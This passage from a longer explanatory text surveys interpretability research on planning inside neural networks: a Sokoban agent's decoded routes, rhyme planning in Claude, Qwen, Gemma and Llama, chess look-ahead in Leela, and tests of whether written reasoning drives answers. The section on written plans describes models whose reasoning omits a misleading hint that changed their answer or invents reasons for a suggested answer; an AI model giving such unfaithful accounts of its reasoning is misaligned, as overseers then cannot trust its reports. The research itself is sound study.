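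A model that passed all these tests would not be relying on a stored answer, a familiar name or any rule of thumb the experimenter had tested. It might still be using a rule nobody thought of. Or, like the Sokoban network when given extra time, it might be improving its choice over many steps by some process other than look-ahead. More puzzles can help expose an untested rule, because any imperfect rule must fail on some puzzle. They are much less helpful for detecting the other kind of process, unless someone can say what it would get wrong.

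## What was found inside a Sokoban-playing network

The Sokoban network of Guez and colleagues solved more levels when given extra time before its first move, but researchers couldn't tell from its moves what it did with that time. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of the same design and looked inside it. They present their results as the first mechanistic evidence that a model-free agent, one with no built-in model of its environment, can learn to plan.

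### The network and three conditions for planning

The agent played Sokoban on a board of 8 by 8 squares with walls, four boxes and four targets. A box won't move if a wall or another box is in the way. In training, the agent lost 0.01 points for every step, gained one point for pushing a box onto a target, lost one for pushing a box off a target, and gained ten for finishing the level. After training for 250 million steps, it solved 97.3% of levels it hadn't seen before.

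The network has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each layer keeps a grid the same size as the board, with 32 numbers for every square, and carries these numbers over to the next pass and the next move. The numbers form 32 maps of the board, which researchers call channels. To update a square, a layer mostly combines the numbers at that square with those at the eight squares around it. Information therefore tends to spread one square at a time, although each layer also receives a rough summary of its whole grid.

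Researchers who work on agents of this kind usually define planning as consulting an explicit model of the environment, which would exclude this network. Bush and colleagues instead set three conditions that a model-free agent could meet. The agent has to form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions, and evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans have to influence what it does. These conditions are close to the working definition of planning, but they cover only planning at the time of the decision, so they exclude looking up a route worked out the night before.

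### Reading the routes

Before training a probe, researchers have to guess what the network might represent. Bush and colleagues reasoned that, because a move in Sokoban affects only neighbouring squares, the network might record its plans square by square. For each square, they asked which direction the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square, and in which direction it will next push a box off it. The answer to each question is up, down, left, right or never. Nobody can know the right answers until the level is over, so a probe that gives them earlier is predicting what the agent will do.

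Each probe received only the network's 32 activations for a single square. With five possible answers, it had 32 × 5 = 160 weights, far too few to solve the puzzle. A comparison probe received the contents of the square on the board instead of the activations. Most squares in most levels are "never" squares, so a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting "never". Bush and colleagues therefore used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that counts both missed and false predictions of each answer. For box pushes, the probe on the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. The comparison probe scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. It scored only about 0.4 even when it also received the contents of the eight surrounding squares.

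When the researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. Many of these routes contained mistakes, especially about how the agent would walk from one box to the next.

Bush and colleagues also used probes to test whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves in order. These probes took a whole layer as input and had 64 times as many weights, but they predicted the agent's moves up to ten steps ahead only a little better than the comparison probes did. So the network apparently stores its plan as a map with arrows on it rather than as a list, or at least not as a list that a simple probe can read.

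A habit-driven network would also contain signals that predict its next few moves, so finding such signals doesn't show that an agent plans. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra passes of computation. Over those passes, the decoded routes became better predictions of what the agent later did, although nothing on the board had moved. This makes habit a less likely explanation.

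They treat this as an improvement in the plan. The score measures how closely the decoded route matches the one the agent eventually takes, so it would also rise if the network were gradually settling on a bad route. But this agent solves nearly every ordinary level, so a closer match should usually mean a better plan.

Another experiment helps clarify what the extra passes do. The researchers built levels with one box and target at the far end of a corridor, and a second target at its entrance with a box beside it. The obvious first move is to push the nearer box onto the nearer target, but this permanently blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one when it was 6, two when it was 10, and three when it was 14.

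An agent that only needed time to take in the board would probably also need longer for a longer corridor. The decoded routes help distinguish this explanation from look-ahead. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, a route grows backwards from the box at the far end, and the plan for the nearer box changes when that route reaches the entrance.

### Changing the routes

The network might contain these routes without using them. To find out, Bush and colleagues tried to redirect the agent. They made 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or long route. Each set consisted of 25 designs in eight orientations. Without intervention, the agent took the short option.

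A trained probe has a set of 32 numbers for each answer. Researchers can add these numbers to the network's activations at a square to make the network represent that answer there. Bush and colleagues added the numbers for "never" at the squares on the short route, and those for a single arrow at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with numbers of similar size from untrained, random probes.

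| Layer changed | Agent takes long path | Same, random probe | Box takes long route | Same, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes succeeded surprisingly often on the agent's path, about 30% of the time on average, though the rate varied very widely between probes. Their success may be because almost any strong disturbance along the short path can make the agent leave it. The comparison between trained and random probes is therefore most convincing for box routes in the third layer, where the trained probes succeeded about 20 times as often. It is least convincing for box routes in the first layer.

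In these levels the researchers made the agent do worse. They also tried to make it do better, using 200 corridor levels like those described above. Without extra time, the agent solved none of them. The researchers then added a single arrow at the corridor entrance, representing the agent stepping inside. When they added it in the second layer, the agent often pushed the nearer box out of the way and solved the level.

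This intervention is the most informative because the arrow concerned only the agent's path, not the box. The researchers supplied something the network would otherwise have needed extra passes to work out, and the rest of its plan changed to fit. An arrow for the box had no more effect than a random one in the second layer, but worked well in the third. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between its plans in the second layer or between the second and the third.

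### How the network builds a route

Bush and colleagues noticed that routes seemed to grow from both ends, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, with several growing at once. They called this parallelised bidirectional search, but based the description mainly on inspecting decoded routes. This search pattern may also be harder to discover than the routes themselves. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans, without giving them the original paper. On average, the agents recovered 8.33 of the original paper's 11 main findings. They did best on the probing results and didn't find the bidirectional search. Chung worked on both papers, so this isn't an independent check.

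Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found much of the mechanism for this search in the weights of another network of the same design. They inspected all 96 of its channels and concluded that 59, which they call path channels, store future moves. For example, a "box right" channel has high values at the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Some path channels store moves up to about ten steps ahead and others store later ones, so the network can represent two different pushes that will happen from the same square at different times. The remaining 37 channels include some that store the next move, some that mark objects such as targets, and 21 that the researchers couldn't interpret.

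Reading moves directly from these channels worked better than using probes. When the researchers tried to change the agent's next move by editing its path, they succeeded 86.3% of the time with the channels and 82.5% with probes for box movements. For the agent's own movements, they succeeded 53.2% of the time with the channels and 20.7% with probes. They think the probes had partly relied on channels that correlate with the plan without affecting it.

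To test whether the network depends on stored plans, the researchers set the stored values of some channels to zero and let the network recompute them. These channels could still respond to the board but couldn't retain anything from earlier. Resetting the 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because resetting more channels would probably do more damage, the researchers also reset 37 randomly chosen path channels. This cut the solve rate by 41.3%, about four times the drop from resetting the 37 other channels.

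The network builds routes with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies identically at every square. Some kernels respond to boxes and targets and place the first few arrows beside them. Others extend the arrows. If the "box right" channel is high at one square, a forward kernel raises it one square to the right, and a backward kernel raises it one square to the left.

Suppose a box is on the first square of a row and its target is on the sixth. The box needs a push to the right from each of squares 1 to 5. In an idealised version of the process, the first step puts arrows on square 1, where the box starts, and square 5, next to the target. The second step adds arrows on squares 2 and 4, and the third completes the route with square 3. Building the route from one end would take five steps. The kernels that turn a route are weaker than those that extend it straight, so routes tend to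 run straight until something stops them.

These kernels contain some information about how the game works. Pushing a box to the right moves it one square right, and the forward kernel moves the arrow by the same amount. The network learned this partial model of how boxes move during training, without being given one.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative values in the path channels. The kernels that extend a route also carry these negative values back along it, which erases its last few steps and lets another branch grow. In one level, a route growing backwards from the target went up past a fork, turned and ran into a wall. The negative values spread back towards the fork, and the route then took the other branch. When the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

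They repeated this intervention across 512 levels, in cases where part of a route had suddenly faded next to a negative value. Making the value positive stopped the fading 85.1% of the time in the channels for distant moves, but only 48.9% in the channels for imminent ones. They say the second figure is lower because negative values in those channels also have other uses.

One of these uses is choosing between routes. If a box could go either down or right from the same square, the "down" and "right" channels suppress each other until only the stronger one remains active. In a level with two equally good routes, the network soon settled on one of them. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. Once a route is chosen, other channels compute the moves the agent needs to carry it out and pass the next move to the output.

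### Does the network evaluate its plans?

There is strong evidence that the network forms routes and that these routes guide its actions. It is harder to show that it evaluates them by their consequences, and for this Bush and colleagues rely mostly on individual examples from levels they designed. In five of these, the network first plans to push a box along a route that can't work, for instance because the agent couldn't get behind the box, and then switches to a longer one. In five others, it plans to push two boxes to the same target and then redirects one of them.

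Bush and colleagues describe the agent as "realising" that its plan won't work, but the decoded arrows show only that the plan changed. The examples also don't show how often the network fails to change a plan when it should. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route after the level had begun, the network found another way in all five of their examples. When they removed a wall to open up a shorter route, the network used it in three out of five. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching, which would be an understandable shortcut but would also limit how far it evaluates its plans.

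Taufeeque and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. They argue that a route disappears because an obstacle blocks it, and they tested this by changing the signal that represents the obstacle. This is a limited form of evaluation, since it checks whether a route is possible but not how good it is.

A further experiment shows how limited the network's planning is. The network usually prefers short routes only because it usually completes them first. The researchers set up a level with two routes from a box to its target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. They started the network with both routes partly drawn, so that each needed two more squares to reach the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one, because that route's signal was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the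 shorter one.

The Sokoban network could still be planning even though it doesn't measure its routes. The search agent in the ten-door maze doesn't measure its routes either, but takes the first one that reaches the exit. Its method guarantees that this route is the shortest, while the Sokoban network's method only makes that likely. People in a hurry also often take the first workable route they think of, and we don't usually conclude that they haven't planned.

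Evaluating a plan could reasonably be taken to include estimating how good its outcome would be. Taufeeque and colleagues think the path channels partly play this role, because targets strengthen a route and obstacles weaken it. But the training penalised every step, so such an estimate should account for a route's length, and the strength of a route doesn't reflect that. The network does evaluate plans in the sense of finding out whether they would get a box to a target, but there is little evidence that it compares how many steps different plans would take.

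Taufeeque and colleagues also can't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and move another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan it chooses. This gap matters because much of the difficulty of Sokoban comes from boxes getting in each other's way. The known mechanism explains much more about how the network finds a route for one box than about how it fits the routes for all four together.

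### What the internals added to the behaviour

The behavioural results left open whether the network used extra time to look ahead, to take in the level or to switch from one habit to another. We now know that routes grow and change during that time, and that adding one arrow by hand can do much the same as the extra time. Taking in the level or switching habits can't explain these findings without an added process that looks a lot like planning.

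Bush and colleagues also compared copies of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training. The network began to benefit reliably from extra time around when the probes could read its routes well. This fits their account but is weaker evidence than the interventions, because many abilities improve together early in training.

Knowing the mechanism also helps to predict and correct failures. The network studied by Taufeeque and colleagues could solve zigzag levels of up to 15 by 15 squares, but failed on larger ones because the signals in its path channels faded as the routes grew longer. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and extend these signals by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares. Its method could therefore work on larger boards, but its signals had been too weak to carry a route that far. The failures alone could have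 suggested that the network had only learned tricks for small boards.

Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and kernels in four more networks of the same design. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of planning in a more ordinary image-processing network trained on Sokoban. Predictions of box movements were most accurate from about layer 10, and predictions of the agent's own movements from about layer 16, which suggests that the network computes where the boxes should go before computing how to get them there. Bush and colleagues also report preliminary results from a network that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man.

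But these are small networks playing games on grids, and the main design suits such games unusually well. Each square on the board has a corresponding place in the network, so the researchers had a good idea of where to look for a plan and what it might look like. A language model has no such board in its activations, so researchers have to work out what form a plan would take before they can test whether the model plans.

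## Planning inside language models: information present and information used

Language models write one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. When a model completes a rhyming couplet, it may select the final word before starting the second line, then write the line to lead up to that word. Or it may write a sensible line and select a rhyme only at the end. Both processes could produce the same couplet. Rhymes are a convenient test of planning because researchers know in advance which word matters and roughly where it will appear.

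### A planned rhyme in Claude

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought.

The researchers trained a second network to describe the model's activations as a long list of features. Most features are zero at any moment, and each ideally responds to a single idea. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme had also changed, and they suited the new ending. In another experiment, the researchers injected features for an unrelated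 word, such as "green", and the word appeared in the new line in 70% of 25 poems, but only when they made the change at the line break.

This is strong evidence that the model planned those particular lines. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the model's weights are secret. The study also doesn't show that the model compared the lines that "rabbit" and "habit" would lead to, which the working definition of planning requires.

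### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for similar mechanisms in Qwen-3, a family of models with public weights. (Ameisen also worked on the Claude study.) They say a model engages in latent planning, meaning planning in its activations, only if it meets two conditions. The first is forward planning, in which an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for that word.

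The paper's simplest example is "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should complete with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model needs some idea of the word that follows. If a feature for "accountant" is already active at "is" and causes the model to write "an", the model meets both conditions.

Hanna and Ameisen argue that decoding a future word from a model's representations isn't enough to show that the model is planning. A probe could easily predict the later outputs of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but counting in twos takes no planning. Even a representation that causes the model to write the later word may not be a plan. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word is "is" whatever the city, so the representation probably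 hasn't affected the words leading up to "Austin".

All five models tested, which had between 0.6 and 14 billion weights, usually got "a" right. The two smallest never wrote "an", and only the largest wrote it more than 80% of the time when the sentence required it. The smaller models could sometimes work out the coming word and still get the grammar before it wrong. In a similar task, they could work out that one dog was left but wrote "there are 1 dog".

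When the researchers set the features for the planned word to zero, the models did worse on sentences that needed "an". When they multiplied the same features by five in sentences where a model had failed, the model did much better, even in the case of the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Neither change made much difference to sentences that needed "a", which a model can get right by default.

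Boosting the planning features had a much weaker effect when Hanna and Ameisen held all the other features fixed. Most of the influence must therefore pass through intermediate features, such as those for choosing an article, rather than going directly from the feature for "accountant" to the word "an" because the two words go together. The choice between "is" and "are" in "is 1 dog left" also depended on features for the coming number. It is harder to believe that the model treats this phrase as one long word, as it might treat "an accountant".

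There is good evidence that these models can look one word ahead. The Sokoban network does more, since it drops a route that meets an obstacle. Hanna and Ameisen's conditions require a goal and some preparation for it, but not a choice between alternatives.

### Looking further ahead

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets, which require a model to look further ahead. The largest of the five models produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, but it usually began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that mark the end of a line of verse became active and made the model draw on the first line for the sound it had to match.

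The researchers then replaced the features for that sound, at the end of the first line, with features for a different sound. The larger models reached the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word of each new line and checked whether the remaining words suited the new rhyme better than the original line did. With the new sound still in place, the models were about equally likely to reach the new rhyme from either line, so this test gave no evidence of backward planning.

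There were exceptions. The largest model sometimes had a feature for "night" active before it ended a line with "in the night". When the researchers boosted features like this in ordinary prose, the models often wrote the corresponding word. Only a few of the results were coherent and led up to the word with a suitable phrase, though larger models produced such text more often. These features appeared in few couplets.

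Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the usual training puts little pressure on models to plan. A model learns to predict each word of an existing text from the correct words before it, so if it wrongly predicts "a", it never has to continue from that mistake. Reinforcement learning may put more pressure on it to plan, because the model continues from its own words. If so, results from these models may underestimate planning in larger models trained with more reinforcement learning.

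In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, on the carrot couplet. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as part of a plan only if it represented a later word and suppressing it early removed that word, changed the next word, and changed at least one word in between. No feature met all these criteria. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last step, so the model seems to have improvised.

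The same model did plan in some programming tasks by this standard. When it was asked to sort a list of pairs by their second item, it had to write a "1" near the end of the instruction, because the programming language counts from zero. A feature for that "1" was active several tokens earlier. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket early and produced a program that failed its test. A model can therefore plan in one task and improvise in another, and we can't tell which it did from whether it succeeded.

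### Rhymes that a probe can find and the model doesn't use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared decoding with intervention in three families of open-weight models: Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line. In the largest model of each family, the probes did much better with activations from the line break than with those from the start of the second line, even though the latter is closer to the rhyme. But when a probe was used to predict ordinary text eight tokens ahead, about the usual distance from the line break to the rhyme, it did no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

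If we had only the probes, we might conclude that all three models had planned their rhymes by the line break. Ma and Rui then used activation patching on pairs of first lines that differed in their last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line with "fear". As the model completed one line, they replaced its activations at a single token with those from the other line, and checked whether the completion now rhymed with the other word. They used five pairs, with 20 completions for each. These are the rates when they replaced the activations in every layer:

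| Model | New rhyme after replacing the rhyme word's activations | New rhyme after replacing the line break's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. When Ma and Rui changed one layer at a time, the line break had its greatest effect in layer 33, where 63% of completions took the new rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%). The rhyme word lost its influence around layer 30, as the line break gained it. The interval is wide because rates ranged from 40% to 90% across the five pairs, but that variation can't explain why changing the line break had almost no effect in any layer of the other two models. Neither size nor family alone explains the difference, since the larger Llama-3.1-70B and the smaller Gemma-3 models didn't use the line break.

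Ma and Rui traced the transfer in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. When they changed only what these heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break, 57% of completions took the new rhyme. This was about nine-tenths of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the best layer. Making the same change to randomly chosen heads had no effect.

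The Qwen and Llama results show that a probe can recover information that a system doesn't use, a point Millière and Buckner illustrated with letters thrown into a pond. The models may copy the rhyme sound to the line break without any later step reading it from that position.

Even for Gemma-3-27B, the experiment shows less than the Claude study did. Ma and Rui scored the rhyme but not the words leading up to it, so they tested forward planning but not backward planning. They also changed the rhyme sound rather than testing for a particular word. Settling on "night" is closer to having a plan than knowing that the line must end in "-ight", which the task already requires.

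### Does looking back rule out planning?

Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B take the rhyme sound directly from the rhyme word in the previous line. This rules out their using a plan stored at the line break, but not planning in general. A transformer can look back at any earlier token each time it writes a new one, so it could plan a rhyme without copying the sound forward. To find out whether a model plans, we need to know when it starts to use the sound and whether the words before the new rhyme fit it.

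Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, examined those words in 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's activations over many lines that ended in one sound, subtracted the average for lines that ended in another, and added the difference at the end of a new first line. This steering, applied at the rhyme word, changed the rhyme in every model. It also changed earlier words in the second line. After a line that ended in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

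To test whether such words prepare for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word, then had the model complete the rest. For example, they checked whether "And stood for years, enduring every" still led to "trick" or a word that rhymes with it. All the models produced the original rhyme sound more often than chance, and lines written under steering led to the new sound about as often as unsteered lines led to their original one.

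Without the steering, this test is behavioural, so anyone could run it on a model whose weights are secret. However, a poem's subject could produce some of the effect. A line about the night may lead to one about the moon, which tends to end in "light" even if the model hadn't planned the rhyme. The steered lines are better evidence because the first line stays the same while the sound changes, although the steering might introduce some subject matter too.

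Maar and colleagues call this kind of planning universal, while Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in couplets. Both teams tested Qwen-3 models, so the difference probably comes from their methods. Hanna and Ameisen changed only the features their search identified as rhyme sounds, and the search missed many. Maar and colleagues intervened much more broadly, changing everything that differed on average between two groups of lines.

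In the Gemma2 9B examples that Maar and colleagues analysed closely, two attention heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affected the next word only near the end of the second line. Both studies are therefore compatible with models that sometimes prepare for a rhyme a few words ahead but seldom choose it before they start the line.

Maar and colleagues also steered at the line break. This had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, which agrees with Ma and Rui's result for Gemma3 27B. But the line break isn't the only source of the rhyme in Gemma3 27B. The model still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues blocked its attention to the rhyme word alone or the line break alone, and failed only when they blocked both. They point out that the Claude study didn't analyse activations on the rhyme word, so Claude may have a second source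 too.

An attempt to repeat the Claude experiment shows why the position of an effect matters. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) used two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one poem, Jacopin suppressed the natural rhyme and injected a feature for "around" at each token in turn. The probability that the model would write "around" next was about one in 20 million when he injected the feature at any token except the last, and 46% when he injected it at the last. The sharp peak resembled Claude's, and Jacopin at first reported that he had replicated the planning site.

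But Claude's peak was at the line break, with a whole line still to write. Jacopin's peak was at the end of the prompt, where the next word was the rhyme, so there were no words before it for a plan to influence. In a note added in July 2026, he corrected the claim and reported that the same intervention at the line break has no effect in these models. This fits Nainani and colleagues' finding that Gemma-2-2B improvised its couplet.

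Researchers could test when a model uses the rhyme by blocking its attention to the first line only while it writes the last word of the second. A model that had already chosen a rhyming word, or had written a line that leads to one, should still rhyme fairly often, but a model that improvises should mostly fail. Unlike removing the first line altogether, as Maar and colleagues did, this would let the model use any plan held in its activations for the second line.

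### Written plans

A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers doesn't have to keep a plan in its activations, because it can look back at the text. This text, called a chain of thought, is output, so it counts as behavioural evidence. But as with a probe, a good plan may be present in the text without the model having used it to reach its answer.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes three properties of written reasoning. It is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and necessary if changing it would change the answer. Reasoning can be sufficient without being necessary, just as the rhyme could be decoded at Llama's line break but had no effect. In one typical failure, someone adds a misleading hint to a question and the model changes its answer to match, but its written reasoning stays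 almost the same and never mentions the hint.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) surveys several such findings, including cases in which a model keeps reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. It also cites evidence that written reasoning tends to reflect how the model reaches its answer more faithfully when the model needs that reasoning to succeed. A written plan is therefore probably better evidence when the model can't solve a maze without writing than when it can solve it at once.

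Unfaithful reasoning can be evidence of latent planning. Maar and colleagues point out that a model that makes up reasons for a suggested answer must have that answer in its activations before it writes the reasons. The answer then shapes the steps that lead to it, as "rabbit" shaped Claude's line. Such a model is planning what to write, even though its written reasoning doesn't describe the plan it is following.

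Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by editing the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) made similar changes to the reasoning of two models that answer questions about sound recordings. It also replaced the reasoning with dummy text to check whether the models were only benefiting from extra computation. It found both models highly faithful on all the tests. But an unchanged answer can be hard to interpret, because the model may not have used its reasoning or may have corrected the inserted mistake.

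*LIFT* (2025) measures how much a step matters by how far an edit to it lowers the probability of the original answer:

faithfulness of a step = log P(answer | question, reasoning) − log P(answer | question, edited reasoning)

If an edit lowers the probability from 90% to 30%, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. But a confusing edit could lower the probability regardless of the step's content, much as random changes often drove the Sokoban agent off its path. A more informative test is to make an edit that implies a particular new answer and see whether the model gives that answer.

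Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested whether small Qwen3 models rely on the reasoning steps they write down. The models received lists of facts about made-up things, each in the form "The r of X is Y", and questions that required following two to six facts in a row. They wrote down the result of each step. The researchers either replaced one result in the text, or left the text alone and replaced the activations at that point with activations from a run in which the step had a different result. In both cases, they knew what the new answer should be if the model relied on the step.

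With Qwen3-4B, editing the text produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases, and replacing the activations did so in 76.9%. Replacing activations at random points in the text did so in only 11.3%. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate at which replacing activations produced the predicted answer fell from 68.4% on two-step questions to 29.7% on six-step ones. So most of the larger model's written steps helped produce its answer, while the smaller model's mattered less as the questions got longer.

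Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text overstates how much a model relies on its reasoning, but their results could also mean that patching understates it. They replace the activations in one layer and leave the original word in the text, so the model may still get the old result from other layers. Even when they replaced the activations for the original fact in the question, which the model had to use, they got the predicted answer only 83% of the time. Some of the gap between 88.2% and 76.9% may therefore come from the limits of patching.

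These questions also don't require the model to choose between options, since each fact leads to the next. Researchers could test for planning with a maze in which the model writes that one route is a dead end and then takes another. They would change the remark to say that the first route is open and see whether the model now takes it. If it does, and other edits of the same length make no difference, the written comparison is guiding its choice. By the working definition, the model plans with the help of its text, even if it couldn't plan in its activations alone.

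## When a network finds the answer and does not act on it

In the Sokoban network, changing a decoded route usually changed what the network did. Researchers have also found look-ahead in a chess network called Leela, but there it is less closely tied to the move the network plays. In thousands of positions, an earlier layer favours the winning move and the network then plays a different one. Whether such a network can plan depends on whether having a mechanism for looking ahead amounts to having the capacity to do so.

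### How Leela chooses a move

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. The search program tries out sequences of moves, using the network to suggest promising ones and estimate who is winning. The whole engine searches by design, as Deep Blue did, so the dispute is about the network alone. The network can play without the search program. It processes a position in a single pass through 15 layers and gives each legal move a probability, and researchers have it play the most probable one.

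The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a token. After the last layer, it computes two lists of numbers for every square, one for moves that start there and one for moves that end there. It scores a move by multiplying two of these lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

score of a move = ("from" list of its first square) · ("to" list of its last square)

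It then discards illegal moves and turns the scores into probabilities. This final step doesn't compare future positions, so any look-ahead has to happen in the layers before it. In training, the network learned to predict how often the search program would visit each move. It could do this by looking ahead itself or by learning rules of thumb, such as favouring a knight move that attacks two pieces at once.

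### Evidence that the network looks ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, report that the network reaches a rating of over 2600 on the website Lichess without external search. To find out how, they collected about 22,500 puzzles that it solves but a weaker version doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third.

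For activation patching, they made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece, that affected Leela's choice much more than the weaker network's. They then replaced Leela's activations for one square at a time with those from the changed board. In layer 10, doing this at the third move's destination lowered the log odds of the winning first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the first move's destination, the largest effect of any other square averaged 0.55.

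One attention head in the chess network often carries information from the third move's destination square back to the first move's. The head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 connections between squares. Setting only the connection between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero together. A simple probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

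These results are strong evidence that the network uses information about its own next move when it chooses the current one. But Jenner and colleagues studied only hard puzzles that the network solves, so we don't know how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also followed a single line of play and didn't test whether the network compares lines.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for signs that a network compares lines of play, using 609 puzzles with two first moves that were about equally good. Disrupting the activations at the destination of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line, as we would expect if it compares the two. In longer puzzles, Cruz used a probe to find traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh (the player's fourth), though the probe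 was much less accurate at that distance.

Cruz says these experiments can't settle whether the network is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. The two may be compatible, because a network that works out where two options lead and chooses on that basis is planning by the working definition, even if it recognises each step from a familiar pattern.

### Solutions that disappear

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tested which move the network would play if it stopped at a given layer. They switched off the later layers' contributions and scored the moves from what was left. In one puzzle, the early layers favoured capturing pieces, layer 9 favoured a check that loses the queen, and the final output was the correct knight sacrifice. In a tournament between the layers, ratings rose from 609 for the first layer to 1,670 for the second-to-last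 and 2,268 for the full network.

Sometimes an earlier layer ranks the winning move first but the final output doesn't. Sandmann and colleagues call these positions "forgotten puzzles". Using much the same selection rules as the earlier study, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They kept only those in which the network finds the player's remaining moves once the earlier ones have been played. Of the forgotten puzzles, 45.6% end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two, where the player needs to foresee only one reply and the mating move after it.

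An early layer might pick the winning move without look-ahead. Most of the solutions begin with a check or a capture, so a layer that gives captures a high score will sometimes pick the right move. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. Their probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Patching showed look-ahead in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles where they could apply the test. They counted look-ahead as present if disrupting the third move's destination had a bigger effect than 95% of disruptions to random squares, so chance could account for only about 5% of the puzzles.

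They then checked whether look-ahead produced the solutions that the network dropped. In 2,068 puzzles that showed look-ahead, the network still ranked the winning move first at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the one connection that Jenner and colleagues had identified removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 connections. Cutting a similar connection in another head as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These figures are minimums because information can also travel by other paths. Look-ahead still operates in most forgotten puzzles, but the experiments show for only some of them that the dropped solution depended on it.

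### Caution as the cause

The solutions to 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice. In 68.3% of them the network instead played a quiet move, roughly one that neither captures nor gives check. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its later layers are biased towards moves that keep the king and pieces safe, and they call these biases "safety priors".

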